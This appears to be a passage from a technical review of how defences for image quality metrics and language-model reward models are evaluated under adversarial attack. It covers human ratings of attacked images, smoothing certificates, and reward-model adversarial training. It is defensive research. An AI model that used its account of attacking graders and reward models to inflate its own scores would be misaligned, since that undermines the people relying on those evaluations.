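By both standard measures, the first defence is perfect and the second makes a mistake. New ratings would show the opposite.

Gushchin and colleagues lower the original ratings when they train metrics on attacked images, but in the benchmark they use the unadjusted ratings to calculate the correlation on attacked images. This probably matters little for most of the attacks, since the attacked images were on average very similar to the originals. It could matter more for the strongest attacks and for those that recolour or distort the picture.

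Who altered the image also affects whether the old score is the right target. If a contestant adds noise to their own entry, the entry is the noisy picture, and its score should reflect any visible damage. If someone else tampered with the picture after submission, the organiser may want to know how good it was before. Purification formulas are built to recover the original's score, which suits the second situation better than the first.

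Researchers could reduce the problem without new ratings by counting only increases from the old score to the defended one. A defence that lowered the score of a damaged picture would then not be penalised. But a defence that scored every picture zero would also have no error, so researchers would also need to check the defence on clean images. The penalty that Tamber and colleagues use to train text graders is one-sided in the same way, while the improved score difference rate for judges also subtracts the change in quality.

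### New human ratings of attacked images

Researchers have asked people about attacked images in a few studies, mostly on classifiers. In *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), 775 people compared clean and altered pictures of faces side by side and rated the damage from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the least. They gave 39,680 ratings, about 33 for each pair. Pairs of identical images averaged only 4.49, so some raters saw damage where there was none. Images altered with a universal pattern scored close to that baseline, which suggests that quality ratings given before the alteration would still have been roughly right.

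The same study warns that the average pixel error can miss damage concentrated in a small area. It recommends that attacks tailored to a single image also limit how abruptly neighbouring pixels change. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected human ratings of attacked images and found that a little more than half of the full-reference metrics it tested agreed well with them. A metric called MAD agreed most closely, and the researchers recommend such metrics over simple pixel distances. Limiting pixel changes therefore does not reliably ensure that people would still give the image its old rating.

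Another solution is to have people check the attacks before using them in a test. Shumitskaya and colleagues describe how Zhang and colleagues did this for the perceptual attack by making several versions of each attacked image with different amounts of distortion and asking observers whether they could see the changes. If a test includes only changes that nobody notices, the old ratings remain a fair target, but the results don't cover visible attacks.

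In Gushchin and colleagues' human study of purified images, participants chose only which of two images looked better, so the study can't provide new ratings of the submitted images. The project page for their benchmark now also lists a human study with more than 60,000 votes, while the 2024 version reported none.

Researchers could afford to collect ratings of the submitted images for non-adaptive attacks, because these attacks don't depend on the defence and the same ratings can be reused for every defence tested. A sample of 500 attacked images with 30 ratings each would need 15,000 ratings, fewer than half as many as the face study collected. Adaptive attacks cost more to cover, because each defence leads to different attacked images, which need their own ratings.

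### Certificates and correctness

A certificate from randomized smoothing limits how far an attack can move the result, but it doesn't show that the result was right. Suppose people give a sharp photograph 70 points and a slightly blurred one 55. After the defender adds heavy noise, the metric gives the sharp photograph 48 points and the blurred one 52, with guaranteed bounds of one point either way. The intervals, 47 to 49 and 51 to 53, don't overlap, so no attack of the permitted size can change this incorrect order.

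Results from *Stochastic BIQA* show that a metric's stability under attack has little to do with its agreement with human ratings. Under the stronger of the two attacks that Shumitskaya and colleagues tested, scores rose by nearly the same amount with plain median smoothing (0.261% of the metric's range) as with an ordinary denoiser added (0.266%). But on unattacked images from the same collection, plain smoothing lowered the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.384, while the version with the denoiser lowered it by only 0.143.

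Shumitskaya and colleagues describe a defended metric by both the largest possible change in its score and the change in its correlation with human ratings.

Outdated ratings are less of a problem for certificates than for other defences, because the changes a certificate covers are usually far too small to see.

### Reward models and the answers they produce

There is no use in restoring a reward model's old scores, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged. Tamber and colleagues use a training method that removes such shifts. The language model writes four answers to each prompt, and the training program subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. It then rescales the results according to the spread of rewards in the whole batch.

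If the five scores in the first example were rewards for answers to one prompt, subtracting the average would give −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30 for both the original scores and defence B, and −2, 2, 0, −1 and 1 for defence A. If rewards for the other prompts in the batch had shrunk by a similar amount, rescaling would stretch defence A's small differences back to the original spread, and training would reinforce the second-worst answer most strongly. A defence that squeezes scores together may therefore have a low score error and still give a language model strong, misleading feedback.

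A reward model that ranks a fixed set of answers correctly may still be inadequate, because training can lead the language model to unusual answers outside that set. A more direct test is to train language models with different reward models, then compare their answers.

The two tests gave conflicting results in experiments by Tamber and colleagues. High-strength adversarial training gave a worse loss on prepared pairs than ordinary training but led to better language models. When the medium-strength and high-strength versions were compared directly, medium strength won 45.6% to 43.4% with the weaker penalty on drifting from the starting model, and high strength won 43.2% to 42.1% with the stronger penalty. Neither difference was statistically significant.

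These results depend on a single judge model, and confirming them with people would take a fairly large study. With the weaker penalty, the medium-strength reward model beat the ordinary one in about 52% of comparisons, excluding ties. A human study would need about 5,000 independent comparisons, each a vote for one answer or the other, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. It would need about 200 if the medium-strength model won 60% of the time.
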